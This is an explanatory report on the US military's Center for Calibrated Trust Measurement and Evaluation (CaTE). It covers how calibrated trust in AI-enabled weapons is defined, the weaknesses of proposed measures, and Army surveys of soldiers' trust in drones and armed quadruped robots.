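# Calibrated trust in military AI: how the CaTE center defines it and tries to measure it

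## What CaTE is and the idea it was set up to measure

The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) is a US military research effort that studies how much soldiers should trust systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) and how to find out whether they trust them the right amount. The Pentagon's research and engineering office launched it in 2023 with the Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a federally funded research center run by Carnegie Mellon University. CaTE's central idea is calibrated trust, which means that an operator's trust in a system should match how much trust is justified for the task at hand.

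A soldier's small drone might mark a figure at the edge of a wood as an enemy fighter. She has a few seconds of video, with a box around the figure, to decide whether to act on it. She may kill a farmer if she accepts a false identification, or the fighter may kill someone in her platoon if she dismisses a correct one. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) pointed out that with decision-support systems like this, harm occurs when people act on a false identification, whereas an autonomous weapon can go straight from a false identification to lethal action. A soldier using an autonomous weapon still has to decide whether to rely on it, but she decides earlier, at launch, when she knows less about what it will encounter.

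American forces already use AI in combat operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the language model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform during Operation Epic Fury.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

People use "trust" for several things that a tester has to keep apart. Trustworthiness is a property of the drone, the degree to which anyone can depend on it for this task in these conditions. In a hypothetical case, nine in ten of its identifications are right in daylight over open ground, but only six in ten are right at dusk among trees. Trust is the soldier's attitude, her expectation that the drone is right when she cannot be sure. Reliance is her behaviour, meaning whether she acts on the identification.

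Any of these can change while the others stay the same. The drone gets worse at dusk, but the soldier may still expect what she expected at noon. A story from another platoon about a drone that marked a shepherd can sharply reduce her trust overnight, although nobody has changed the software. She may hold fire even when she trusts the identification completely, because her orders require a second observer. She may also act on an identification she doubts if she is under fire and has no other information.

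Her trust is calibrated when she expects the drone to be right as often as it actually is in the conditions she is in. She overtrusts it if she expects nine right answers in ten at dusk, and undertrusts it if she expects six in ten at noon.

With calibrated trust, a soldier can judge how much checking the drone needs in general, but not which of its identifications are wrong. If she correctly expects nine in ten to be right, and therefore acts every time, she will also act on the wrong one. Appropriate reliance means acting on the right identifications and overriding the wrong ones. To do that, she needs some way of telling them apart, such as a second sensor, her own view of the ground, or a confidence score from the drone that actually drops when the drone is likely to be wrong.

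### Where the idea comes from

These distinctions come from research on cockpits, ships and factories, and most of them are older than the machine learning that CaTE deals with. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms for how people relate to automation. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or biases their decisions. Disuse is neglecting it or using it too little. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who have to work with the result, so that the operator's job becomes whatever the machine leaves over. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. Some bad reliance therefore starts with whoever designed the job, and a program that adjusts soldiers' trust can't fix it by changing their attitudes.

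Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse mainly to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the thing they want to detect is. Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 people, ten of whom are fighters. It correctly flags nine of the ten, but it also flags one in ten of the other 990, which makes 99 false alarms. Its maker can truthfully call it 90 percent accurate, since it sorts 900 of the 1,000 people correctly. Yet only nine of its 108 flags, or one in twelve, are right. A soldier who relies on the 90 percent figure will overtrust every flag. A soldier who has learned from experience that most flags are wrong may start ignoring them all and miss the nine real fighters. The trustworthiness that her trust should match therefore varies with how many of the people in the field are fighters.

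In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See reviewed research on trust and asked how designers could help people rely on automation appropriately. They discussed cases where people relied on it too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

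Lee and See defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help her reach her goals when the situation is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The most widely used definition at the time, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), made trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and some researchers went further and defined it as the behaviour itself. Lee and See objected that behaviour has too many other causes, such as workload and people's confidence in their own skill. An operator may trust the automation and intend to use it but not have time to switch it on. Lee and See therefore treated trust as the attitude in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitude to intention to action.

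The choice complicates measuring trust in the field. A log of how often soldiers followed the drone's advice records reliance, while a questionnaire at best captures trust, so neither can replace the other.

### What well-placed trust requires

Lee and See described the fit between trust and automation by means of three properties.

CaTE takes its name from calibration, which is how closely a person's trust corresponds to what the automation can do. Lee and See drew it as a graph, with capability on the horizontal axis and trust on the vertical axis. The diagonal represents good calibration. Above it is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and below it is undertrust (Lee and See wrote "distrust"), which can lead to disuse.

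Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. When it is poor, a large change in what the machine can do produces only a small change in trust. Suppose the soldier expects the drone to be right 7.5 times in ten whatever the light, when it is right nine times in ten at noon and six at dusk. If she flies half her missions at noon and half at dusk, her trust is perfectly calibrated on average, but she undertrusts the drone at noon and overtrusts it at dusk. A tester who asked her only once, at the end of the week, how much she trusted the drone would miss both errors.

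Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system and to the right moment. The drone may hold its position well in a crosswind but be poor at telling a rifle from a spade. If a soldier trusts its identifications because she has watched it fly well all morning, her trust has low functional specificity, since she is trusting the machine as a whole instead of judging each function separately. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it follows momentary changes in the drone's performance, as when smoke drifts across the camera, whereas trust with low temporal specificity responds only to long-run changes.

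Lee and See also identified three bases of trust: performance (what the automation does and has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust that rests on only one can be fragile. A soldier who knows only that the drone has been right all week has no other reason to trust it after its first bad mistake. If she also understands that it identifies people by shape and movement, she may be able to work out that a man carrying a ladder caused the mistake, and keep using the drone where there are no ladders.

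The operators least inclined to trust machines are not necessarily the safest. In their review, Lee and See cited an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See tentatively suggested that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do. This is a single surprising result, but it is some evidence against treating general wariness as a substitute for calibration.

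The graph also shows how difficult CaTE's task is. To place one soldier on it, a tester must measure both her trust in the drone and the drone's reliability, for the same task, in the same conditions and on the same scale. The example avoided the problem of scale by expressing her trust as a number of right answers out of ten. Soldiers who fill in questionnaires circle a 4 out of 5, and it is far from obvious what hit rate a 4 corresponds to. If the scores rise after a training course, the soldiers trust the drone more, but whether their trust is better calibrated depends on how reliable the drone is.

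*Developing AI Trust* (2024), an introduction for people who test and evaluate military systems, makes a related distinction between trustworthiness, which centers on the technology, and trust, which depends on the relationship and the context. Different stakeholders therefore call for different tests. The older vocabulary is still in use. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, which is about people working with AI agents under time pressure, starts from Lee and See and from Parasuraman and Riley.

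### How the center began

Kimberly Sablon, then the Pentagon's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, announced CaTE at a defense industry conference in August 2023. The day before, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI*, the center would start as a pilot before the fiscal year ended on September 30, with about $20 million. The Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering would sponsor the center and SEI would coordinate it, with other partners inside and outside the department. Sablon said the money would fund the pilot through fiscal 2024, and she hoped the 2025 budget would sustain it.

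She said the center would develop standard methods for measuring and calibrating trust in teams of people and machines, and for providing "evidence for assurance", which means documented grounds for believing that a system will do what it should. Companies selling to the Pentagon could then use the same frameworks as the people testing their products. Soldiers would take part in design and trials, beginning with tabletop exercises, whose results would feed into simulations. There would also be degree or certification programs in testing AI responsibly. GovCIO Media's *DOD is Standing Up a Pilot Center to Help Assess AI Trustworthiness* reported that Sablon told the same conference the department had to think about different levels of interaction between humans and autonomous systems, and about how to balance their roles. In 2024 the plan was broadly the same. Her slides, published as the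 Office of the Assistant Secretary for Critical Technologies' *Cognitive Autonomy*, set out four strands for CaTE: a metrics framework, experiments with soldiers, workforce education, and ethics and security by design.

Some official statements treat trust as something to build up, which fits poorly with the word "calibrated". Sablon said in 2023 that trust evolves naturally when soldiers train together, and the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI made it a tenet to "ensure warfighter trust". But if a drone is right six times in ten at dusk and the platoon expects nine, calibration means lowering trust. A center that measured calibration honestly would sometimes have to report that soldiers trusted a new weapon too much.

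In April 2024 the center's host, Carnegie Mellon University, described CaTE in *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* as a multiyear project with all the military branches and the first such hub led by a nongovernmental organization. It also stated that there were "no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI systems". The center had been announced only about eight months earlier, so this describes where it started more than how well it had done.

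### What is publicly known since then

CaTE has little publicly traceable output. In April 2025 SEI published a CaTE guidebook by Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning. That year, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal assigned to develop trust measures under CaTE described its data collection with soldiers in a conference paper (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*). SEI staff have also written about trust in AI outside the center, but that work does not represent CaTE's views.

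The $20 million of 2023 is the only public figure for CaTE's funding. It is unclear whether the 2025 budget sustained the center, as Sablon had hoped. Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote that they were still collecting and analysing data, and that "future funding for the CaTE effort" would support a full interpretation. This suggests that they expected the work to continue, but it doesn't establish that the money came. Sablon (2025) also listed CaTE among the department's AI efforts in keynote slides that went online that June, describing it as a systems-engineering approach to developing trust.

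The public record contains no CaTE publication, budget or statement of status from 2026, and no announcement that the center has closed. This lack of records is weak evidence about whether the center is still operating, because part of its work was never going to be public. The Army laboratory held its first discussions with soldiers in a classified space and screened the transcripts for sensitive information.

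## How SEI defines calibrated trust and proposes to assess it

SEI's definition of calibrated trust compares trust with what users currently believe about the automation, whereas Lee and See compared it with what the automation can do. The definition comes from Gardner and colleagues, who wrote for SEI in 2023. Carol Smith, who leads the trust lab in SEI's AI division, used it the next year in a conference talk, *Letting Go of the Numbers*, where she described calibrated trust as a "psychological state of adjusted confidence" that matches users' "real-time perceptions of trustworthiness". Neither text is a CaTE publication.

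### Trust that matches a mistaken perception

If the soldier with the drone believes that nine in ten of its identifications at dusk are right, when the true figure is six in ten, she will accept many false identifications. She still counts as calibrated under this wording, because her confidence matches her perception. Few people seem likely to fail such a test, since most trust a machine about as much as they think it deserves. The exceptions are people whose feelings lag behind their beliefs, such as a soldier who knows that the drone's record is good but can't bring herself to act on it. A persuasive sales briefing could raise a whole platoon's perceptions and trust together, and every soldier would still count as calibrated.

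Smith added that calibrated trust is "a true understanding" of what the system can and cannot do, rather than overtrust or undertrust. The slides for the talk, Smith's *Letting Go of the Numbers* (2024), define it as trust that "matches system capabilities". The soldier at dusk does not have calibrated trust by either definition, because she is wrong about the drone. The phrase about real-time perceptions can be read charitably as a description of how calibration happens. An operator sees only evidence of a system's reliability, and has to adjust her trust as that evidence changes during a mission. That is a reasonable point about the process, but it doesn't tell a tester how to judge whether trust is calibrated. For that, the tester needs the clause about true understanding, and has to check the operator's understanding against the system's measured performance.

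SEI's account of trustworthiness has a similar problem. Smith, again following Gardner and colleagues, defined it as a property of a system that provides evidence of being dependable in its context of use and whose users are aware of its capabilities while they use it. Including awareness makes sense, because a drone is more dangerous when nobody in the platoon knows its limits, and a tester can check awareness by asking soldiers where the drone tends to fail. But SEI Webcasts (2023), announcing a talk by SEI researchers, made trustworthiness "dependent on end users' confidence" in the system. Users can be confident in a system while knowing little about its capabilities. If their confidence makes the system more trustworthy, overtrust partly justifies itself, and trust can no longer be calibrated against something independent of it.

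### Smith's case for measuring the system

Smith's main argument was that a system's trustworthiness can be measured, whereas trust is "complex, transient, and personal" and "cannot easily be measured". Her example was a colleague, Robin, who has had good results with a generative AI system and therefore tries it on a task that requires retrieving specific wording. The system does badly. Robin, who trusted it too much before the failure, may now trust it too little and avoid it even for work where it would help, although the system hasn't changed.

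Smith also thought that developers rely too heavily on numbers such as accuracy. In her slides, she compared this to an overnight flight to Rome that arrived more than 20 minutes early and used less fuel, but served its meal late and left passengers less time to sleep. She considered tests of accuracy, robustness and speed necessary but not adequate, and listed five measures of trustworthiness: fairness, likelihood of failure, explainability, usability and usage.

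Fairness covers harmful bias and the related problem of a system that gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. In a high-stakes example on one slide, a system predicts that a person organized a protest when she was merely in town at the time. Likelihood of failure concerns whether users can find out how unsure the system is. In Smith's example, a vision system attaches confidence scores of 0.22 and 0.96 to what it detects, and a user who sees the scores can decide where to bring in another sensor. This works only if the scores are accurate. Smith listed several reasons why a system may meet conditions that its training data did not cover, including a degraded sensor, a change of context and new kinds of object. Explainability concerns how the system reaches its decisions, and usability concerns how well people can work with it. Usage is how much people actually use the system, which developers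 can log.

The slides contain no scale for any of the five, no threshold and no rule for combining them. Usage fits the list poorly because it is a form of reliance, so it depends on soldiers' orders and workload as well as on the system. Nobody can score explainability or usability without specifying a user, since an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a soldier with a few seconds to decide. Much of what Smith counted as trustworthiness therefore depends on the user nearly as much as trust does.

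CaTE set out to measure trust, which Smith considers hard, and gave the task to the Army laboratory of Mezzacappa and colleagues. The two positions are compatible if Smith's "cannot easily" means difficult rather than impossible. A measurement of trust may be difficult to make, and may hold only for certain people in a certain week, and still be worth having. CaTE needs one because a tester could apply all five of Smith's measures perfectly and still not know whether a given platoon overtrusts its drone. Smith's argument does count against giving a weapon a single trust score that stays the same from unit to unit, like its weight or range.

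The Pentagon's testers also consider trustworthiness easier to measure objectively than trust. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) leaves it to military leaders to manage differences in soldiers' experience, training and personality.

### Why matching rates is not enough

An invented example shows what a measure of calibration has to detect. A system's identifications are right 90 percent of the time by day and 60 percent at dusk. An operator sees equal numbers in each condition and accepts 80 percent in both. In this example, only her trust affects how many she accepts.

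| Condition | System is right | Operator accepts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 90% | 80% | 10 points too low |
| Dusk | 60% | 80% | 20 points too high |
| Average | 75% | 80% | 5 points too high |

A tester who saw only the averages might well pass her, because her undertrust by day partly offsets her overtrust at dusk. In Lee and See's terms, her trust has poor resolution.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) proposes to address this by measuring soldiers' trust across operational conditions. It also defines trust as properly calibrated when soldiers' reliance "matches the system's performance". If "matches" means that the rate of reliance should equal the system's success rate, following the definition leads to bad decisions.

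A second invented system is right 80 percent of the time in all conditions. Its operator accepts 80 percent of its identifications at random, because she cannot tell which are wrong. Of 100 identifications, 80 are right, and she accepts 64 of these and rejects 16. Of the 20 wrong ones, she accepts 16 and rejects 4. She has made 68 correct decisions (64 acceptances and 4 rejections). If she had accepted everything, she would have made 80.

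More generally, if the system is right with probability *p* and the operator accepts a fraction *a* of its outputs at random, her share of correct decisions is

*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) = (1 − *p*) + *a*(2*p* − 1).

This rises with *a* when *p* is above one half and falls when *p* is below it, so an operator who can't tell good outputs from bad ones does best by accepting all of them or none.

An operator who accepts 80 percent of the outputs can also make many more than 68 correct decisions, or somewhat fewer. One who accepts exactly the 80 right identifications makes 100 correct decisions, while one who accepts all 20 wrong ones and 60 right ones makes 60. To tell these operators apart, a tester has to record which outputs each accepted and whether those outputs were right.

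So far all errors have counted equally, but when identifying enemy fighters, some errors are worse than others. Suppose a commander judges that acting on a false identification is five times as bad as dismissing a true one. Accepting an identification then makes sense only if it is more than five times as likely to be right as wrong, which means a probability above about 83 percent. With the first system, a soldier who has no other information should accept every identification by day, when 90 percent are right, and none at dusk, when 60 percent are. Her reliance then goes from 100 percent to zero, so a tester who expected reliance to equal performance would fail her in both conditions, even though her expectations of the system can be exactly right in both.

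### What human-machine teaming adds

The operator in these examples can only accept or reject the system's output. In human-machine teaming, designers choose which decisions she makes, when she can override the system, and what evidence she receives in time to use it.

Evidence about which identifications are doubtful can help the operator make many more correct decisions. If the second system marks 20 of its 100 identifications as doubtful, and 15 of those are wrong, an operator who rejects the doubtful ones and accepts the rest makes 90 correct decisions instead of 68. She still accepts 80 percent, and her overall trust in the system need not have changed. Experiments are needed to determine whether real confidence displays help people this much.

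The Department of Defense distinguishes three arrangements for who decides. With a human in the loop, the system recommends an action and a person approves or rejects it. A human on the loop monitors the system and steps in when something goes wrong. With the human out of the loop, the system acts without oversight. One system may switch between all three during a mission, so the department wants testers to cover the transitions too, including cases where the system relies on a human to intervene and nobody does.

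The arrangement also affects what a tester can infer about trust. Someone in the loop leaves a record of acceptances and rejections. Someone on the loop mostly leaves a record of inaction, which could mean she trusts the system or has stopped paying attention. Someone out of the loop made her decision before launch, so the mission log contains no further evidence about her trust.

Handing control between human and machine is a hazard even when the operator's trust is well calibrated, because she may be unsure which of them has control. The autonomous-systems guidebook describes a team that carried out a hazard analysis before a flight test, after the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes were complete. The team found that some handover procedures were ambiguous, and that the maneuver intended to make the transition safe might not be safe. In all, it found 50 further safety-critical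 issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures.

Smith proposed rules for dividing work between people and AI systems. People should be able to override, appeal and reverse a system's significant decisions, and the system should explain them. Responsibilities should be explicit, and a person should always be responsible for final decisions that affect someone's life or health. These rules are hard to apply to weapons, because nobody can reverse a lethal strike and an override is of little use without time to use it. In missile defense, according to the Department of Defense, the time to respond to an incoming munition may be so short that the operator can't intervene effectively, trusts the system blindly, or refuses to trust it. The operator then has formal control over the decision but little opportunity to exercise judgement.

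Measuring the team as a whole is harder than measuring either member. In its February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems, the Department of Defense gave the example of a person and an AI-managed sensor watching a large area together. They might share the area or split it, and either might change the split. The department called metrics for this kind of cooperation "still evolving". In its autonomous-systems guidebook that September, it called its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming "not yet comprehensive or mature". Both guidebooks came from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, which also sponsors CaTE, and the second appeared two years after CaTE's launch. The September remark is good evidence that the Pentagon still lacked the standard methods CaTE was supposed to help supply, though it was not a judgment of CaTE itself.

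### What the guidance asks testers to do

CaTE's own guidance is the April 2025 guidebook on lethal autonomous weapons by Mellinger and colleagues. This account relies on SEI's description of the guidebook, quoted in *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*. The guidebook emphasizes "system trustworthiness and operator trust". It recommends ways to discuss and design for trust, calibrated trust and ethics, drawing on emerging practices, metrics and tools. This sounds more like a collection of promising methods than a settled standard. The description does not specify how to measure operator trust or what result would count as calibrated.

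The Pentagon's February guidebook is more concrete. It lists 13 aspects of how people work with AI systems, taken from the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and gives testers an action for each. Two of the actions come close to testing what Smith called a true understanding. Testers should find out how well soldiers can use their mental models to predict what the system will do, and how much they know about its limitations. For example, a tester could show soldiers a set of scenes and ask which ones the drone would get wrong. Their answers could be marked right or wrong, so testers wouldn't have to interpret a rating such as 4 out of 5. The Department of Defense also wants testers to judge training by its effect on representative soldiers, not on engineers, contractors or "golden" crews. In September it added that testing a human-autonomy team takes more than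 questionnaires about users' impressions.

Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research center, focused on the evidence about a system. *The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (Steinmetz, Naugle and colleagues, 2025) grades what developers know and communicate about a system in five areas: performance, bias and robustness, transparency, safety and security, and usability. Each area has four levels, from "not addressed" to "comprehensive", and a system reaches a level only by meeting all of that level's criteria. For performance, level 2 requires a known result on at least one task similar to the one the user cares about. Level 3 requires systematic evaluation on that task itself, with some estimate of uncertainty. Level 4 also requires developers to have measured how well people do their own work with the system.

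A high grade for performance means that developers know the performance well, even if it is poor. The drone could earn a high grade at dusk even if it were right only six times in ten, provided its developers had established that figure properly. This makes the model useful for calibration, since a soldier can trust a mediocre system appropriately if she knows how well it performs. Each grade applies to one system and one task. Steinmetz and colleagues pointed out that a nuclear nonproliferation analyst needs more assurance than a curious student. The model adds defined levels to Smith's list and drops usage, but it does not measure how much users trust the system. A soldier can still overtrust a drone that has excellent documentation, especially if she hasn't read the documentation.

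### Which users, and how often

In *Developing AI Trust*, Razin and Alexander argued that testers cannot assess trust or trustworthiness apart from a system's users and other stakeholders, and that one assessment is not enough. In their view, trustworthiness depends on the user's goals, the environment, the constraints and the level of risk. An operator mainly needs to understand what the system is for and when it will work, while a developmental tester needs to see more of the algorithm.

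This objection goes too far when applied to the drone's accuracy. If the drone flies a fixed route at a fixed height, the share of its identifications that are correct doesn't depend on who will later read them, and a tester can measure it without soldiers present. Users matter when they affect performance, for instance by choosing the height and angle, and when someone has to decide whether 90 percent is good enough for the purpose. The objection is much stronger for trust, because a result from one platoon may not hold for another that has heard a bad story about the drone, or for the same platoon after a software update. As the Department of Defense noted, even tests of the machine provide only a snapshot when the system keeps learning in the field.

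A standard measure is still possible on these terms, but it would have to standardize the procedure, not the score. It could specify the task, the conditions, the kind of operator, how to record which outputs she accepted, and which events require a new test, such as an update or a move to different terrain. Each result would apply only to a particular group at a particular time. Even agreeing on a procedure would be progress, since Razin and Alexander count more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems.

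How people used the scores would also matter. Razin and Alexander observed that vendors generally have an interest in maximizing trust, while testers should try to find out whether it is warranted. If a contract rewarded high trust scores, a company could meet its target by making soldiers overtrust the product. A contract that rewarded a small gap between trust and performance in each condition would be harder to exploit.

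Repeated testing with many groups is expensive, and the Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could face billions or trillions of combinations of conditions. Testers can't measure trust in all of them, but they can measure it near the points where the system's performance changes sharply. The department already recommends this method for choosing where to test the machine. For the drone, that means flying with soldiers shortly before and after it gets dark, to see whether their trust falls when the drone's accuracy does.

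## What surveys and field observation of soldiers have shown

CaTE's published evidence from soldiers comes from the Army's Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal. Mezzacappa and colleagues at the laboratory gathered questionnaires, recordings and group discussions from 114 soldiers, mostly infantry, at six events. They published their methods but no trust scores, and concluded that their new questionnaire might not measure trust clearly. Their paper is therefore better evidence of how hard soldiers' trust is to measure than of how much soldiers trust these weapons.

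### From a tabletop to live fire

The team concentrated on two weapons, a drone that can drop munitions and a four-legged robot (a "quadruped") that carries a gun.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered trust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | 13 | Wargamed two missions, with and without robots | After each scenario |
| Live drone demonstration | 10 | Watched four drone systems and handled the equipment | After each of the four demonstrations |
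| Virtual environment | 26 | Fought with a simulated drone and quadruped | After the simulation |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Fought mock battles with simulated munitions | Before and after training, after platoon missions, after company missions |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used the quadruped and AI mission-planning systems in platoon exercises | Before and after training, after the exercises |
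| Live fire | 18 with the drone, 6 with the quadruped | Dropped training rounds from the drone, practised with the armed quadruped | Before and after training, after hands-on use |

The total of 114 is the sum of these groups, so it would count anyone who attended two events twice. The paper's online abstract gives "over 80 Soldiers" but leaves out the demonstration and the live fire.

At the tabletop exercise, a retired general led the soldiers through the moves and countermoves of two missions, an attack and the seizure of a foothold. They played each mission without robots, then with the equipment the Army might have in 2030 (four armed quadrupeds and five lethal drones) and in 2040 (eight quadrupeds and ten drones). Because these robots existed only on paper, the soldiers' answers show what they expect of such weapons, but their trust could not be compared with actual performance.

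The force-on-force exercises lasted three weeks, by day and by night. Eleven of the 18 soldiers belonged to a platoon that trained with the drone, took it into the mock battles and answered trust questions throughout. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of training on trust from that of experience. If the platoon's trust rose during training and fell after its first missions, the training may have led the soldiers to expect too much of the drone.

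Besides handing out questionnaires, the researchers lived for a month alongside the soldiers and commanders who were learning the new systems, starting before the training. They attached audio recorders to uniforms and packs, clipped cameras to operators, and filmed the planning, the fighting and the reviews afterwards. Such recordings could capture behavior that a rating can't, such as an operator ignoring a warning or checking a result twice, but the paper reports no findings from them.

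The virtual environment used terrain and scenarios from the tabletop exercise, and the team built in the errors that operators and machines had made in that exercise and in the mock battles. The researchers also measured soldiers' performance and their reliance on the simulated weapons. Calibration is probably easiest to test in a simulation, because the designers know whether each figure on the screen is an enemy and can set how often the machine is right. The paper doesn't report how the 26 soldiers' trust or reliance compared with the simulated weapons' performance.

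### The questionnaires that already existed

Mezzacappa and colleagues could have relied on established questionnaires. The most widely used one comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), which became a journal article in 2000. Seven graduate students in linguistics or English helped to choose a list of words, 120 people at a university rated how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust, and other participants compared 30 of the words in pairs. The researchers grouped similar words and turned each group into a statement for people to rate from 1 to 7. The 12 statements include "The system is deceptive", "I am wary of the system" and "The system is dependable". Another, "The system is reliable", came from a group of words that includes "honesty", "friendship" and "love".

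The participants had judged words, not a machine they had used, so Jian and colleagues wanted further experiments to validate the scale. Researchers would make a system perform worse and check whether people both relied on it less and rated it lower.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) tested a trust questionnaire on 270 people recruited online, who read a description of a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical diagnosis app that performed either well or badly. Those who read favorable descriptions gave trust scores 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations higher, a very large difference, and people with higher scores were more willing to follow the system's recommendations. The questionnaire can evidently detect a big difference in described performance, but these readers had nothing at stake and only stated what they would do. The paper also produced a three-item version,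 which would suit soldiers who have to answer repeatedly between missions.

Scores on a trust questionnaire can change with a system's performance and still be too high. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'* found that the original scale was skewed toward positive ratings. Such a scale could make a platoon that undertrusts its drone look well calibrated, or make a well-calibrated platoon seem to overtrust it.

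Respondents to Schaefer's 2016 questionnaire estimate what percentage of the time a robot will "function successfully", "malfunction" or "act consistently". HRI Scale Database's *Trust Perception Scale-HRI* (2024) lists 40 such items. The percentages partly solve the problem of scale, because a tester can compare an expected success rate of 80 percent with a measured one. But respondents also estimate how often the robot will be "friendly" or "a good teammate", for which there is no obvious measured rate. An overall score that averages all the items is still a percentage, but a tester has no measured rate to compare it with.

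The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST), which Wojton, Porter and colleagues published in 2020, came from military testing. It has four statements about understanding (for example, "I understand the system's limitations") and five about performance (for example, "The system performs consistently"). Its scores predicted scores on related measures in samples of both military-affiliated people and civilians.

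TOAST did less well at predicting what people do. In *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, Porter and Fealing (2022) had 294 online participants sort bullets from empty casings with an automated helper that was right either 90 or 60 percent of the time. After a first round, in which people chose case by case whether to use the helper, TOAST scores had fallen among those with the 60 percent helper and had not changed significantly among those with the 90 percent one, so TOAST did reflect poor performance. By the end of a second round, however, scores had practically no correlation (−0.03) with reliance, which Porter and Fealing measured by how people's choice to sort by hand changed as the penalty for errors rose. This measure captures sensitivity to the stakes more than overall use of the helper, so TOAST may still be related to other kinds of reliance. But the result makes TOAST a doubtful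 basis for predicting whether soldiers will use a weapon when a mistake would have serious consequences.

Mezzacappa and colleagues objected to all three questionnaires for a different reason. They considered the questions too general for weapons in battle, and pointed out that most of the validation data came from civilians or from young military personnel with little experience of soldiers' operations. They also thought that the stress of battle and the lethality of the weapons might change what trust involves. This is plausible, but their paper includes no comparison showing that the new questionnaire detects something an established one misses. They planned to use both kinds, so they may be able to make that comparison.

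### An AI or a "battle buddy"

The team wrote its own questionnaire for the tabletop exercise, with advice from experts at the West Point military academy. A cadet working as an intern put the researchers in touch with a major and a sergeant first class who had extensive experience of military schools. The questionnaire combined ratings from 1 to 5, true-or-false questions and short written answers.

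The survey was distinctive in asking respondents to choose between an AI and a "battle buddy", the fellow soldier one relies on in combat, and letting them explain each answer. The questions covered tasks with lives at stake, such as staying concealed, not firing on one's own side, providing covering fire, protecting a flank, and carrying out an order to kill without constant supervision.

Asking a soldier to compare a drone with a colleague makes the questions concrete, and she may well find this easier than deciding whether the drone "has integrity". But her answer depends on the colleague as well as the drone. A soldier with an excellent buddy may rank a good drone below him, while a soldier with a careless buddy may prefer the same drone, and both can be right about how reliable it is. The comparison therefore measures preference. To measure calibration, a tester would also have to find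 out how well both the drone and the buddy perform.

The same laboratory ran separate surveys between December 2023 and September 2024, with support from CaTE. In *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that soldiers expected autonomous weapons to make units more lethal and more likely to survive, but did not consider them possible battle buddies, teammates or substitutes for human fighters.

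### Four factors and a doubtful measure

To find out what the new questionnaire measured, the team ran a factor analysis, which groups questions that people tend to answer in related ways. The assumption is that the answers in each group reflect something in common, called a factor. Researchers read the questions in each group to decide what that factor might be.

Using answers from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercises and the engineering event, Mezzacappa and colleagues found four factors:

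- following the mission plan and functioning properly
- negligence or danger of the device
- how the device compares with a soldier
- an "odd outcome", made up of questions favorable to trust that had negative loadings, meaning that the answers ran in the opposite direction to the factor

The team concluded that this version of the survey "may not be a clear measure of trust" because the factors did not fit the expected pattern. They also blamed a few confusing or double-barreled questions. For instance, if a question asks whether a drone is accurate and safe, a soldier who thinks it is accurate but dangerous has no good answer. The team planned to use these findings to improve later versions.

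The odd factor may be less of a problem than it looks. The sign of a factor is arbitrary, so if all of its questions load negatively, an analyst can reverse it. Similar questions loading in opposite directions would be more worrying. The paper doesn't give the loadings, so readers can't tell which happened. The analysis also drew on at most 67 soldiers, some of whom answered several times, and repeated answers from one person are not independent evidence about how the questions fit together.

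An Army study outside CaTE was more open about how it handled repeated answers from the same people. In *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) analysed 503 completed copies of the Jian questionnaire from 91 people, then repeated the analysis with one copy per person. Both times they found two related factors, trust and distrust, although Jian and colleagues had treated these as opposite ends of one scale. Part of the split may come from the wording and order of the statements, since all five distrust statements are negative and come first.

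In a reanalysis of one experiment with 20 participants, Wright and colleagues also found that people who thought the system was less reliable gave lower scores on the trust statements in all four conditions. Scores on the distrust statements were significantly related to perceived reliability in only one condition. This tentatively suggests, given the small sample, that the trust statements are better candidates for a calibration test.

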